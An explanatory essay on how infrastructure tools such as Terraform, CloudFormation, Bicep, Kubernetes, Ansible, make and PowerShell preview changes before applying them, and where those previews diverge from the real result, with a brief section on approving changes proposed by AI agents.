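# Dry-run previews and change diffs as a model for approving automated actions

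## What a preview-and-approve system consists of

A preview is a tool's description of a change it would make, produced beforehand so that a person or program can approve the change or stop it. Programs that manage rented servers list what they are about to create and destroy, database software prints the method it has chosen for a query, and code-review sites display the lines that an edit adds and removes. Reviewing a preview protects people only to the extent that the actual change matches it. A preview's *fidelity* is how closely the two match, and it varies a good deal between tools and sometimes between lines of the same preview.

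### One change, from request to result

Suppose a server needs more memory. On Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing capacity, a customer gets more memory by changing the server's *instance type*, a label that fixes the size of the machine. HashiCorp's *Manage infrastructure*, a tutorial for the company's tool Terraform, works through such a change. Terraform starts from a text file in which the user describes the servers they want. The file in the tutorial asks for a t2.micro, and the user runs the planning command with the larger t2.large in its place. Terraform looks up the running server, compares it with the request and prints the differences, among them these two:

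```
~ instance_type = "t2.micro" -> "t2.large"
~ public_ip = "34.216.162.36" -> (known after apply)
```

The tilde marks an update to an existing object, and the arrow points from the old value to the new one. Terraform can't show the new IP address yet because AWS will assign it during the change. It hides 36 unchanged attributes, and the final line shows one object to change and none to add or destroy.

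The server is still unchanged at this point, and the tutorial doesn't apply this particular change. If a user ran the apply command, Terraform would read the server's current state again, draw up a new plan, print it, and wait for the user to type "yes" before changing anything on AWS.

A later change in the same tutorial does run to the end. The user moves the server into a new private network. AWS can't move an existing server between networks, so Terraform plans to destroy it and build another. The plan lists 16 additions and one destruction, the user types "yes", and the final report shows the same totals.

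### The parts

The left-hand side of each arrow is the tool's record of the *current state*. Terraform keeps a state file from its last run and refreshes it from the remote system before planning. HashiCorp's *Terraform Resource Instance Change Lifecycle*, written for plugin developers, gives two reasons why the refresh can miss things. Some settings are write-only, so no program can read them back, and a cloud service may have features that the plugin cannot query. Users can also skip the refresh to save time, but HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* warns that the plan may then be incomplete or wrong. A difference between the recorded and real state caused by changes made outside the tool is called *drift*.

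The *proposed change* is what the user asks for. It can be a *desired state*, a description of how the system should end up, from which the tool works out the steps. The t2.large request is an example. It can also be an *imperative action*, a command or script that lists the steps without stating the end result.

The tool computes a *predicted result* from the current state and the proposal, and this usually includes more than the user asked for. Our user wanted only a bigger server, but the plan also includes a new IP address. Someone who approved the request without reading the prediction would find out about the address when other programs stopped reaching the server. HashiCorp tells plugin writers that the planning call predicts only the "approximate effect" of the apply step.

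*Approval* can come from a person typing "yes" or from a *policy gate*, an automated rule that blocks or flags a proposed change. The *apply* step then makes the change. HashiCorp's *Resource Lifecycle*, an older document, states the ideal that the plugin must apply the diff as prescribed "and do nothing else". It also explains that the plugin receives the current state and the approved diff during this step but cannot see the user's configuration file, which limits the chance that the plugin alters the change.

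A *record* of the plan connects approval to the apply step. Below the server plan, Terraform printed a note that the user had not saved the plan, so it could not guarantee to take exactly these actions on a later apply. A *saved plan* solves this by storing the plan in a file, which the apply step runs instead of computing a new plan. HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan* lists the contents of such a file. It holds a snapshot of the configuration, the versions of Terraform and its plugins, and the state before the run. For every object, it also holds a "before" value, an "after" value and a list of values still unknown.

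Applying a saved plan does not prompt for approval, so the team has to approve the changes earlier, when it reads the printed plan. The saved file can then be applied on another machine or another day. However, the file stores secrets in plain text, even those the user has marked as sensitive, so the team cannot share it freely.

A record of the plan is also useful after the change is applied. In the tutorial's output for the network move, the plan lists the server to be replaced as i-0c636e158c30e48f9, but the apply log shows Terraform destroying i-0fbb487cbdf2eb6ed. The tutorial probably combines output from two runs. In a live system, though, such a mismatch would be worth looking for, and only someone who had kept the plan could spot it.

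### Three kinds of preview

Tools arrive at their predictions in quite different ways, and the way matters for how much weight an approver can put on them.

The server plan is a *diff*, a computed difference between two states. A word processor produces one when it compares two drafts of a letter and marks the changed words. That comparison can be exact because both drafts exist. The server's new state doesn't exist yet, so the tool has to predict it, and a mistake in the prediction becomes a mistake in the diff.

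In a *dry run*, the real system carries out an operation without its lasting effects. An online shop's checkout page does something similar when it runs the real stock, tax and delivery calculations for a basket without charging the card. Kubernetes, a system for running applications across many machines, offers a dry run for every request that would modify something. According to the Kubernetes documentation, the request goes through every usual stage except the last, storage. Plug-ins known as admission controllers may reject or alter the request, and the server merges it with the existing object, checks that the result is valid, and returns the object it would have stored. Kubernetes' *KEP-576* (2018), the design proposal for the feature, gave its purpose as finding out whether a request would have succeeded and what would have happened. A dry run can therefore catch a refusal that a comparison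 of two descriptions would miss. It doesn't cover anything that happens after storage, such as starting the application.

Some dry runs are incomplete. Ansible configures machines by running a list of tasks, each through a small program called a module, and its dry run is called check mode. Ansible's *Validating tasks* explains that modules without support for check mode "report nothing and do nothing". Check mode also generates no output for tasks whose conditions depend on the results of earlier tasks. A short list of changes may therefore mean that little will change, or that several modules reported nothing.

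An *estimate from a model* is the loosest of these. A navigation app, for example, estimates the arrival time before the trip is made. The manual for PostgreSQL, a widely used database, shows the planned execution of a query that reads a whole table, with an estimated total cost of 445.00 (in arbitrary units), an estimated 10,000 rows of output and an average row width of 244 bytes. A copy of the manual hosted by the company Crunchy Data describes the cost as "the planner's guess" at how long the statement will take. Nobody expects such a number to be exactly right, so it is useful to know how far off it tends to be.

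One screen can combine these methods. HashiCorp's hosted version of Terraform, for instance, uses the planned values in the diff to estimate the change in a customer's bill. An error in the diff would carry through to the estimate, where it would be harder to see.

### Fidelity and its three failures

Fidelity is how closely the preview matches what the apply step does. A faithful preview can still show a bad change, such as deleting the wrong server. A preview can be unfaithful in three ways: it omits something that happens, shows something that does not happen, or shows a value that turns out different.

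The server plan has an example of an unshown effect. Terraform describes the change as an update "in-place", which sounds gentle. But AWS's *Change the instance type for your Amazon EC2 instance* states that the customer must stop the server before changing its type and should plan for downtime, which may last some minutes. No line of the plan mentions a stop. A reader who knows AWS well might infer one from the changing IP address, and others would not. (The tutorial's commentary goes wrong in the other direction and has Terraform replacing the server, which the plan itself does not.)

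Downtime here comes from an AWS rule, but a bug can also cause it. Nutanix sells software for running virtual machines, and the changelog of its Terraform plugin lists a bug in which increasing a running machine's memory powered it off. A diff of settings can easily omit such *side effects*, which are changes to something beyond the object or setting that the action targeted, because it has no row for temporary downtime.

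A preview can also miss changes that are worse than downtime. Bicep is Microsoft's language for describing resources on its Azure cloud, and its preview command is called what-if. DeeNaxic (2024), in *Deploying to Azure API manager removes manually uploaded certificates*, reported that what-if listed no changes for a service, and that the deployment then removed security certificates someone had uploaded by hand, causing faults in the running system. This is one user's account on a public bug tracker, so it doesn't show how often this happens. The failure is plausible, though, because the certificates were drift, and a tool that works from a file is likely to miss what was never in the file.

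Microsoft's *Bicep What-If* documents several gaps in the preview. What-if does not show resources that a deployment brings in through certain links to other templates. When it cannot analyse a module, it may leave out every resource inside, and versions of the command-line tool before 2.75.0 do this without any message. It also stops expanding nested templates after 500 of them, or after five minutes, and labels the remaining resources "Ignore". Resources that the deployment will not touch get the same label, so an approver cannot tell whether an "Ignore" resource will be left unchanged or was never checked.

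What-if also shows changes that will not happen, which Microsoft calls *noise*. If Azure applies a default setting that the user's file does not mention, what-if can list the setting as deleted even though it will remain. When what-if cannot resolve a function, it compares the current value, such as "true", with the unresolved text of the expression and reports a change every time.

Microsoft's sample confirmation screen for what-if lists five changes to a virtual network. Three are real: a missing owner tag, a wider address range and a deleted subnet. The other two look like noise, since one removes a setting that appears in neither version of the file and the other adds a setting that both versions contain with the same value. All five carry the same plain symbols, and the reader can only answer yes or no. Microsoft wrote that reducing noise was its main aim while what-if was in public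 preview. That was a sensible aim, because people who see false deletions every day will learn to approve deletions without checking them.

The remaining failure, a previewed value that differs from the real one, occurs in the Kubernetes dry run. The server generates some fields while handling a request, such as an object's unique identifier or the network address assigned to a service. According to the documentation, a dry run's values for these fields will probably differ from those of the real request and should not be relied on. The 2018 design would have avoided much of the problem by leaving the identifier and the generated name blank. Terraform is stricter. According to HashiCorp's guidance for plugin writers, it raises an error if a value after the apply step differs from the one in the plan.

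A blank like this is an *unknown value*, which the preview marks as undetermined until the change is made. Terraform's "(known after apply)" is the standard example. What-if does something similar for a timestamp, printing the unevaluated expression "[utcNow()]" instead of a time. An unknown value gives the approver less information, but it is not a failure of fidelity, because the preview contains no prediction that the result could contradict. Whoever approves the server plan accepts any IP address that AWS may assign, so they need to decide whether that is acceptable before typing "yes".

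An effect missing from the preview is probably the most dangerous failure, because the approver has no reason to ask about it. False alarms waste the approver's time at first and later make them less attentive. A preview can also be right when the tool produces it and wrong by the time anyone acts on it, because the system has changed. The interval between approval and execution is called the *time-of-check to time-of-use gap*, and HashiCorp advises checking the final plan again just before applying it. To limit the damage when a preview misses something, engineers can use a *staged rollout*, applying the change to a small part of the system and widening it only if nothing breaks. When an effect cannot be erased, they may offset it with a *compensating action*, such as a refund.

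### Approving what an AI agent proposes

AI agents have made these questions more pressing. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step and carries it out through other software. Agents now propose changes to real servers, databases and code, often stopping to ask a person first. An engineer who reads a Terraform plan has usually written the change and has some idea of what the plan should contain. A person answering an agent's question may not have written the change or know what to expect, so they depend more on what the screen shows. The screen may show only the proposed command, with no predicted result. The approver then has to work out the effects alone and may miss some.

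## How an infrastructure plan is computed and what it promises

Terraform prints a predicted result for every change it proposes, and HashiCorp has published rules for how the actual result must match the prediction. Terraform checks most of these rules on every run. The rules strictly constrain the values of settings but don't cover other effects, such as the stopped server in the t2.large example.

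### Reading a plan

HashiCorp's *Change infrastructure*, a tutorial for Google Cloud, makes three successive changes to one server. The plan below combines them in shortened form, with a separate server for each change.

```
  # google_compute_instance.reports will be created
  + resource "google_compute_instance" "reports" {
      + id           = (known after apply)
      + machine_type = "f1-micro"
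      + name         = "reports"
    }

  # google_compute_instance.web will be updated in-place
  ~ resource "google_compute_instance" "web" {
        name = "web"
      ~ tags = [
          + "dev",
          + "web",
        ]
    }

  # google_compute_instance.worker must be replaced
-/+ resource "google_compute_instance" "worker" {
      ~ instance_id = "3944132344841508591" -> (known after apply)
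        name        = "worker"
      ~ boot_disk {
          ~ initialize_params {
              ~ image = "debian-cloud/debian-11"
                     -> "cos-cloud/cos-stable" # forces replacement
            }
        }
    }

Plan: 2 to add, 1 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

Each block covers one object, which Terraform calls a *resource*. The comment above the block gives the resource's name in the configuration file and the planned action. Every line in the first block has a plus sign because the server doesn't exist yet. The user chose the server's name and machine type. Its identifier is an unknown value because Google will choose it.

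The second block has a tilde, as the t2.large change did. The name has no symbol and doesn't change, while the server gains two tags. Adding tags is usually harmless, but firewall rules in Google's cloud can apply to servers by tag, so a new "web" tag could open this server to outside traffic under a rule that doesn't appear in the plan.

The third block is a *forced replacement*. The symbol `-/+` means Terraform will destroy the server and then create another, and the note "forces replacement" marks the line that caused it. Here the cause is the disk image, which Google's cloud cannot swap on a running server. The summary line counts a replacement as both an addition and a destruction, so three servers produce a total of four. If the number before "to destroy" isn't zero, it is worth finding the block it came from.

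In the tutorial's full output for this replacement, the disk block ends with a note that Terraform has hidden two unchanged settings. The plan that first created the server shows that one of them is `auto_delete = true`, which makes Google delete a disk along with its server. Whoever approves the replacement is therefore also approving the loss of everything on the old disk, but Terraform hides the `auto_delete` line because its value stays the same.

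### From the real objects to the printed plan

Terraform uses a separate plugin for each service, called a *provider*, to read and change the real objects. Its core program has no code for Google's or Amazon's services and calls the provider's functions in a fixed order. HashiCorp defines each call and the limits on what the provider may return.

The first call is the refresh, which HashiCorp describes as a best effort. For every setting that differs from the record of the last run, the provider has to determine whether the value itself has changed. Sometimes the service has only returned the same value in another form, for example with different spacing. HashiCorp calls this *normalization* and wants the provider to keep the old form. If the value differs in substance, it is drift, and the provider should return the real value. A provider that mistakes normalization for drift adds noise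 to the plan, and one that makes the opposite mistake hides a real change. The tutorial's replacement plan includes such noise, showing the server's network changing from a long web address to the short name "terraform-network" even though both refer to the same network.

Terraform doesn't always report drift that the provider finds. According to HashiCorp, it may report a change made outside Terraform if that change could have caused another action in the plan. A user who only wants to update Terraform's records, perhaps after an emergency repair, can run a refresh-only plan, which proposes changes to the records but not to the real objects.

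The core then merges the configuration with what the provider read. If the user set a value, Terraform uses it. If the user left a setting blank and the provider is allowed to fill it in, Terraform uses the current value. HashiCorp calls settings that a provider may fill in *computed*. In the t2.large example, the merged result would have the new machine size and the old IP address.

The result is only a draft, which the provider turns into a *planned state*. The provider must keep every value exactly as the user wrote it, except that it may return the current value if the difference has no practical significance. For a computed setting that the user left blank, it may plan any value of the right type or mark the value as unknown. The AWS provider replaces the old IP address with an unknown value at this step.

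The provider also determines whether a change requires replacing the resource. HashiCorp's *Plan modification* explains that plugin authors attach a rule named RequiresReplace to any setting that the service cannot change in place. The "forces replacement" note therefore depends on whether a plugin author read the cloud company's documentation correctly, possibly years earlier.

When one resource refers to another's unknown identifier, the first plan has an unknown value in both places. HashiCorp's current toolkit for plugin authors adds many more unknown values, because once anything about a resource changes, it marks every computed setting that the user left blank as unknown. Plugin authors then have to fill in the values that will stay the same. *Plan modification* describes a shortcut for this, UseStateForUnknown, that copies the old value into the plan.

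In the forum thread *Best practices for handling "known after apply" plan verbosity in TPF resources*, a plugin developer shows a plan that updates a single resource without copying existing values forward, so that even a zone's identifier appears as "(known after apply)". The developer also notes that if a copied value does change, the apply step ends in an error. Plugin developers thus choose between a cluttered plan and one that may show values that turn out to be wrong. The cluttered plan is safer for any single run, but an approver who scrolls past forty unknowns every day may eventually miss the one that matters.

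### The second plan and the comparisons

The first plan is usually incomplete, so Terraform plans again after the user approves. It works through the resources in dependency order, so when it reaches one, the values it needs from other resources are available. Terraform calls the provider's planning function again with these values and compares the new plan with the first. If they agree, the provider makes the change and returns the resulting state, which Terraform compares with the second plan.

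Both comparisons apply to each setting separately, including settings nested inside others. These are the outcomes they allow:

| First plan | Second plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| a known value *v* | *v* | *v* |
| unknown, of type *T* | still unknown | any value of type *T* |
| unknown, of type *T* | a known value *w* of type *T* | *w* |

Any value known in the first plan must be identical in the second plan and in the result, with text matching byte for byte. A HashiCorp comment in Terraform's source code describes such a result as a "valid completion" of the partly unknown plan. The result may not contain any unknown values.

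The rule for unknown values is much looser. A type is a broad category such as text, number or true/false, so an unknown text value could be any text. Terraform's core can narrow this a little, for example by recording that a value will not be empty or will begin with certain characters. Otherwise, approval covers any value the type allows, and a policy gate that tests the plan file has no value to test.

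Terraform also requires the provider to carry out the planned action. *Does a framework resource plan modifier run multiple times like a validator?*, a thread on HashiCorp's forum, describes a plan that listed a resource for replacement even though nothing about it was going to change. An important setting was unknown in the first plan, and the provider treated the unknown value as a change. The user austin.valle, apparently one of the framework's developers, advised the provider's developer to request a replacement only when the new value is known.

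The developer was concerned that the need for a replacement might then come to light only after the user had approved a simple update, which seemed "a little late". In that case, Terraform stops with the error "Provider produced inconsistent final plan" and reports that the provider changed the action from an update to a deletion followed by a creation. The next plan then shows the replacement, and the user can approve or reject it. The developer leaned towards following the advice because the error would be very rare. That seems to me the right design, because a user may approve a plan that needlessly destroys a resource, and Terraform would then carry it out, whereas the error leaves the resource in place.

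Terraform compares the two plans for a resource before changing it, so it may already have changed other resources when it finds a mismatch. *Provider produced inconsistent final plan*, a GitHub bug report by ralvarezmar, includes the log of such a run. Terraform spent 13 minutes and 20 seconds modifying a Kubernetes cluster on Azure, then stopped with an error at the next resource, a local file of connection details for the cluster. A second run succeeded. Another user had the same error at each of five successive Kubernetes upgrades.

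The log also shows that ralvarezmar was applying a saved plan. A HashiCorp tutorial describes saved plans as "guaranteeing" that the changes Terraform applies match the approved ones. That word doesn't quite fit this run, because Terraform made one approved change and left out another. The same tutorial says, more accurately, that Terraform "will only perform the changes listed in the plan". Approving a plan limits how Terraform can change the listed settings, but it doesn't ensure that Terraform finishes, and a half-applied plan can leave the infrastructure in a state that nobody reviewed.

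Terraform compares the plan with the result only after making the change, so it can report a mismatch but cannot prevent one. The report can also be a false alarm. A HashiCorp support article describes the message "Root resource was present, but now absent", which users can get just after creating an object. Cloud services sometimes report success before a new object is visible to other requests. If the provider looks for the object before then, it finds nothing, and Terraform reports an inconsistent result. The object may well exist, but it is missing from Terraform's records, so the user has to import it or delete it and start again.

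This check is also limited because Terraform compares the plan with the state that the provider returns and does not inspect the cloud independently. A provider that copied the planned values into its response without reading the object back would pass.

### Where the plan and the result still differ

HashiCorp exempts some plugins from the rules. Terraform 0.12 introduced stricter checks than the toolkit plugin authors used at the time, and many plugins still use that toolkit. When one of them breaks a rule, Terraform usually logs a warning and continues. HashiCorp's *Resources* gives an example in which the user enters "value" and Terraform records "VALUE". It acknowledges that most people run Terraform with logging off, so hardly anyone sees the warnings.

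If a second resource uses the altered value, Terraform may report such a fault there and attribute it to the wrong plugin. A commenter on ralvarezmar's report, who appears to know Terraform's internals well, suggested this as a possible cause of the Azure failure but stressed that nobody had proved it. Plugin authors can switch the strict errors back on for each type of resource, although HashiCorp says that some violations are unavoidable until the author moves to the newer toolkit. An approver can't tell from the printed plan which toolkit produced a given line, even though the toolkit determines whether Terraform will enforce that line.

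Some plans list updates that never happen. Another HashiCorp support article shows a plan that lists two changes, only one of which is made in the apply step. The configuration contains a *data source*, a read-only lookup, that is set to wait for a resource that is about to change. Terraform therefore postpones the lookup until the apply step, and the plan shows a value in a second resource, which uses the result, changing from "some data example" to "(known after apply)". The lookup then returns the same text as before, so the second resource needs no update. Terraform's rules allow this because an unknown value may become any value of its type, including the old one. HashiCorp recommends removing the waiting instruction where possible and letting Terraform work out the dependencies from the references between resources.

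A planned deletion can also leave the real object in place, because some services offer no way for a program to remove it. Applying the plan then removes the object only from Terraform's records, and the real object stays until someone deletes it by hand. *Plan modification* includes a sample warning for this situation, but the user sees a warning only if the plugin's author wrote one.

A larger gap comes from *provisioners*, which users can attach to a resource to run commands on the new server or on their own machine. *Provisioners*, from the open-source Terraform fork OpenTofu, explains that a plan cannot include their actions "because they can in principle take any action". A plan for a server with a provisioner may therefore describe the server exactly but show nothing of what the provisioner's commands do to it.

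### Change sets and the function that lost its memory

AWS's own tool, CloudFormation, manages a group of resources, called a *stack*, that the user describes in a file called a *template*. A *change set* is a preview of an update to the stack. AWS's *Update CloudFormation stacks using change sets* warns that a change set doesn't guarantee that the update will succeed. CloudFormation checks for common causes of failure when it creates the change set, including syntax errors, name conflicts and service limits, but conditions that arise during the update can still stop it.

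CloudFormation's counterpart to Terraform's unknown values is the "dynamic" change, whose value it can determine only during the update. AWS's *Example change sets for CloudFormation stacks* distinguishes these from "static" changes, whose values CloudFormation can determine beforehand. A separate field shows whether the resource will be replaced. In one example, a user changes a server's tag, machine type and login key. A new tag never requires a replacement, a new machine type sometimes does, and a new key always does. CloudFormation applies the most intrusive of the three and marks the server for replacement.

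Without the new key, the field would have listed the replacement as conditional, and the user would have had to look up the conditions in the reference for that setting. A conditional replacement is a weaker commitment than Terraform's. A Terraform plan has to specify either an update or a replacement, and Terraform stops if the provider later tries to change one to the other. Someone who executes a change set with a conditional replacement has agreed to either outcome, perhaps without noticing.

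The tools differ more in how they handle drift. An ordinary change set compares the new template with the last deployed one, not with the live resources. AWS's *Safely Handle Configuration Drift with CloudFormation Drift-Aware Change Sets* illustrates the danger with Lambda, a service that runs small programs, called functions, on request. A team deploys a function with 128 MB of memory. During an outage, an engineer raises it to 512 MB by hand in the AWS console, and the function recovers. Later, another developer who doesn't know about the repair sets the template to 256 MB and deploys it.

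The change halves the function's memory, from 512 to 256, and the outage may return. The ordinary preview shows the memory doubling because it compares 128 with 256. This is worse than a missing line because it reverses the direction of the change, so a careful reviewer who checked whether the function would still have enough memory would be reassured.

Terraform would probably have avoided this mistake. Its refresh reads the live value, so the plan would show 512 becoming 256 unless someone had turned the refresh off. The reader might still wonder where the 512 came from.

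AWS (2025) announced a second kind of change set on 18 November. A *drift-aware* change set compares the new template, the previous template and the live state, which CloudFormation reads when it creates the change set. For the Lambda function, the console shows a live value of 512 MB and a proposed value of 256 MB, and a "View drift" button brings up the original 128 MB. From the original value, a reviewer can tell that someone changed the setting outside the template, and so has reason to ask them why before overwriting it. In AWS's example, the developer cancels, raises the template to 512 MB and creates a new change set. This one is labelled "Sync with live" because the template now matches the function and CloudFormation only has to update its records.

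The two kinds of change set also differ when a deployment fails. AWS's *Using drift-aware change sets* states that a drift-aware deployment rolls resources back to their actual state before the update, rather than to the previous template. For the Lambda function, the older behaviour would presumably restore 128 MB, which is a quarter of the memory that ended the outage and less than the function would have had if the developer's increase had succeeded.

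Executing a drift-aware change set, which uses the REVERT_DRIFT option, brings every drifted resource in the stack into line with the template, including resources that the developer didn't edit. AWS presents this as a benefit when a developer has opened a server group to remote logins for debugging and forgotten to close it. The template hasn't changed, so an ordinary change set is empty, while the drift-aware one would remove the login rule. In another stack, though, the same mechanism could undo an emergency repair that people still depend on. The change set lists each reversal, so the approver has a chance to catch it, but the list may be much longer than the edit that prompted it.

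The live comparison also has gaps. CloudFormation falls back on comparing templates for 27 resource types that AWS lists, and for passwords and other values it cannot read back. It deliberately leaves alone some settings that AWS itself adjusts, such as the number of servers in a group that grows and shrinks with demand. It also cannot correct drift in settings that cannot be changed after creation. The change set records whether each "before" value came from the live resource or from the last deployment, and it lists the drifted settings that CloudFormation will ignore, with reasons. An approver should check the live resource before relying on a "before" value that came from the last deployment.

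## Why a desired state can be previewed exactly and a script usually cannot

Terraform and CloudFormation can show a value as it is now and as it will be after a change because the user has already supplied most of the new values. A script specifies only steps, so a preview tool has to work out their result, and sometimes it can do that only by running them.

### When a preview is exact

Let *s* be the present state of a system and *t* the target state that the user has described. The preview is the difference between them, diff(*s*, *t*). Now let *r* be the state after the apply step. The preview is exact if it equals the real change, diff(*s*, *r*). Provided that nobody else changes the system in the meantime, this follows from three conditions:

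1. The tool can read *s*, so the "before" values are the real ones.
2. The configuration fixes *t* fully, so that only one state satisfies it.
3. The tool reaches *t* and has no other effects, so *r* = *t*.

All of these usually hold for something simple like a server's tags, but each of them can fail.

When Terraform takes over an existing object, which it calls importing, it sometimes cannot read all of the object's current state. If the service offers no way to read a setting, HashiCorp lets the provider leave it blank. The next plan can then show the setting changing from nothing to the configured value, even if the object already has that value. If the setting is a database password, the approver can't tell whether applying the plan will change the password or write the same one again.

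Pulumi, a competitor of Terraform, normally works without checking the live system. Pulumi's *Resource registration* explains that the tool compares the target with a recorded snapshot of the state. The preview command has an option to refresh that snapshot first. Without the refresh, a Pulumi preview would presumably be wrong about the hand-repaired Lambda function in the same way as an ordinary change set.

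Configurations also leave some values unspecified. HashiCorp mentions servers that receive a default network interface because the user did not specify one. In an example from Pulumi's *Update plans*, a user names a storage bucket "my-bucket" and Pulumi adds a random suffix, making it "my-bucket-6209a55". A preview and a later update could easily produce different suffixes. If the user saves the preview as a file, which Pulumi calls an *update plan*, the file includes the random seed, so the update generates the same name. This makes the target definite, but only for choices that Pulumi makes itself, not for values such as an IP address that AWS will choose.

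Provisioners, the commands that Terraform users attach to a resource, violate the condition about other effects. HashiCorp's *Use provisioners to perform post-apply operations* describes cleanup commands that run just before Terraform destroys a server. If the user sets the number of servers to zero, Terraform runs the cleanup and then destroys the server. If the user deletes the server's whole block from the configuration, that also deletes the cleanup command, so Terraform destroys the server without running it. The plan lists one server to destroy in both cases and doesn't include provisioner commands, so an approver who expects the cleanup to save the server's logs would have to know this rule to notice the difference.

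### A script with three steps

Suppose a new colleague, Ana, needs access to a folder of reports. The accounts system gives each user an ID number, and access rights refer to that number. A script for this might look as follows (the commands are invented):

```
create-user "ana"
id = find-user-id "ana"
grant-access --user $id --folder "reports"
```

Each step of a script starts from the state that the previous step left, and it may also use what earlier steps returned. The last line here needs a number that doesn't exist until the first line has run. A dry run withholds the first line because it changes something, and everything after it goes wrong:

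| Step | Real run | Dry run |
|---|---|---|
| Create the user | The system creates Ana's account with ID 1042 | Skips the step |
| Find the ID | Returns 1042 | Finds no such user |
| Grant access | User 1042 can open the folder | Stops with an error, or prints a grant to nobody |

The dry run could also produce a plausible but false preview. Suppose the script uses the guest account whenever its search finds no user. The dry run would then show guests getting access to the reports, which the real run would never do, and a reviewer might reject a harmless script.

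In a desired-state tool, the user describes an account and a grant, and writes the grant's user as a reference to the account's ID. In Terraform's notation, the plan would look roughly like this:

```
  + resource "account" "ana" {
      + id   = (known after apply)
      + name = "ana"
    }
  + resource "folder_access" "reports" {
      + folder  = "reports"
      + user_id = (known after apply)
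    }

Plan: 2 to add, 0 to change, 0 to destroy.
```

The ID is an unknown value, like the new server's IP address. Terraform can plan the grant without the ID, so it can list both objects and leave the ID blank. The script's dry run needs the ID because `grant-access` is an ordinary command that requires a real one. If every command accepted a placeholder and passed it along, a script's dry run could produce much the same preview, but few commands do.

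The printed plan doesn't show that the two unknown values are the same number, so a reviewer has to read the configuration to be sure that the access will go to Ana.

### Dry-run modes and their limits

The missing-user problem occurs in practice. GNU make builds software by running lists of commands called recipes, and its `-n` option prints the commands instead of running them. *GNU Make bug report* (Sumegi, 2022) describes a recipe that created a directory called `logs`, then called make again and used the program `tee` to write the output to a file in that directory. The recipe worked in a real run. Under `-n`, make skipped creating the directory but still ran the second command, and `tee` failed because the directory didn't exist. Sumegi's team used such dry runs as release checks, which produced false failures.

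Make ran the second command because of an exception to the `-n` option. According to the GNU manual, the option doesn't affect lines that begin with a plus sign or contain `$(MAKE)`, the usual way for one make to call another. The inner make also receives `-n` and prints its own commands, but everything else on the line, such as `tee`, actually runs. Make also runs any recipe needed to update makefiles that the main one includes. Someone who uses `-n` to inspect an unfamiliar makefile safely may therefore run parts of it.

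Paul Smith, who maintains GNU make, replied within hours that this was not a bug. In *Re*, Smith (2022) wrote that make could not do better and that authors have to write recipes that can cope with `-n`. He suggested testing for the option and leaving out `tee` when it is set, or putting a plus sign before the command that creates the directory so that it runs even in a dry run. The plus sign makes the preview work by carrying out part of the change. That is reasonable for an empty directory, but nobody would want to create Ana's account just to preview the grant.

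Ansible's check mode has a similar exception. A task's author can mark it to run for real even in check mode, and Ansible's example is a command that "will always make changes to the system". Anyone reading the check-mode report needs to know whether any task is marked this way.

Most Ansible modules do one kind of thing, such as installing a package, so their authors can write code that predicts the outcome. But the `command` module runs whatever the user types. Its documentation says the command is arbitrary and "cannot be subject to the check mode semantics".

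As a workaround, Ansible lets the user name a file that the command creates or removes. Ansible skips the command if the file it should create already exists, and check mode can use the same test to predict whether the command would run. *Enable check_mode in command module*, the Ansible change that introduced this prediction, calls it a heuristic and notes that check mode still skips the command if the user names no file. Even with a file name, Ansible predicts only whether the command would run, and the command may do far more than create one file.

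Some commands have their own dry-run option. *Ansible*, a post on a personal blog, shows how to use this option in check mode with rsync, a program that copies files between directories. The example marks the task to run even in check mode and adds rsync's dry-run option, so that rsync lists the files it would copy. This gives a much better preview than skipping the task, but whoever writes the task has to remember both settings. If the task has the mark but not the rsync option, it will copy the files during the check.

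PowerShell, Microsoft's command language, relies on each command's author to implement the preview. With the `-WhatIf` option, a command should describe its changes without making them. In *Everything you wanted to know about ShouldProcess*, Marquette runs a command to delete every file in a folder with this option, and PowerShell lists the three files it would delete. The command's author wraps the code that makes the change in a test called `ShouldProcess`. Under `-WhatIf`, the test prints a description and returns "false", so PowerShell skips that code. Marquette recommends placing the test as close to the change as possible, so that the setup and validation before it still run and the user sees any errors.

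The author supplies the description and can replace the whole message with any text. PowerShell doesn't compare the message with the code inside the test. If the author later changes the code but forgets the message, the preview will describe the old behaviour. Any change outside the test will happen during the preview.

Marquette also warns that `-WhatIf` doesn't always carry over when one command calls another. It normally does, but not when a script or a function in one script module calls a function in another. Most modules that people write or download are script modules. Two modules can each preview correctly on their own, yet one can make real changes when the other calls it while running with `-WhatIf`. Marquette calls this "very dangerous" and advises authors to pass the setting on explicitly each time. That seems like good advice, but it doesn't protect people who run modules whose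 authors don't follow it.

If a provisioner fails while Terraform is creating a server, Terraform cannot determine how far the provisioner's commands got. It marks the server as *tainted* and plans to destroy and re-create it on the next run, because HashiCorp regards this as the only way to ensure the server is created properly. Users can tell Terraform to ignore the failure, but they may then be left with a half-configured server.

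### Steps that are safe to repeat

An operation is *idempotent* if running it twice leaves the system in the same state as running it once, or *f*(*f*(*s*)) = *f*(*s*). Setting a function's memory to 256 MB is idempotent, but adding 128 MB to it is not. Applying a desired state should be idempotent, because once the system reaches the target there is no difference left to apply. A simple test of a desired-state tool is therefore to run the preview again right after the apply step. If the second preview isn't empty, one of the conditions for an exact preview has probably failed.

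Script authors can get some of this by checking before they act. In *Add condition when command/shell modules should return OK (not changed)*, a thread on an Ansible mailing list, a participant, Mark, suggests one task that checks whether a record is present and another that adds it if necessary. In Mark's sample, the second task runs when the check returns zero. If the check follows the convention that zero means success, the sample adds the record exactly when it already exists. This may just be a slip in a quick email, but hand-written checks are easy to get wrong.

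Checking first doesn't automatically give a preview, either. Check mode would skip the first task because Ansible cannot detect that the command only reads, and the second task depends on the first task's result. The author can fix this by marking the first task to run even in check mode, which is safe here because the task changes nothing.

Idempotence mostly helps after a failure. Ana's script isn't idempotent, so if the last line fails, a second run will try to create another account for her. HashiCorp tells users to make cleanup commands safe to rerun because Terraform runs them again if they fail.

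### An ordinary program that produces a target

Pulumi's users describe their infrastructure in ordinary programming languages, such as Python or TypeScript, and the preview runs the program. This seems to contradict the argument so far, but the program doesn't make the changes itself. Whenever it declares a resource, Pulumi adds that resource to the target state and compares it with the recorded state. In effect, the program is a calculation that produces a configuration. (Since the calculation really runs, a line that sends an email would send it during the preview.)

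The preview works until the program needs a value that doesn't exist yet. Pulumi represents such a value with a placeholder called an *output*. If Ana's grant takes her ID directly as an input, the preview lists the grant with an unknown ID, as Terraform does. The program can also create the grant inside a function passed to Pulumi's `apply` method, which runs the function once the ID is available. Pulumi doesn't run the function during the preview because there is no ID yet, so the grant is missing from the preview. Pulumi's *Accessing single outputs with Apply* warns against this because the preview may not match the actual changes.

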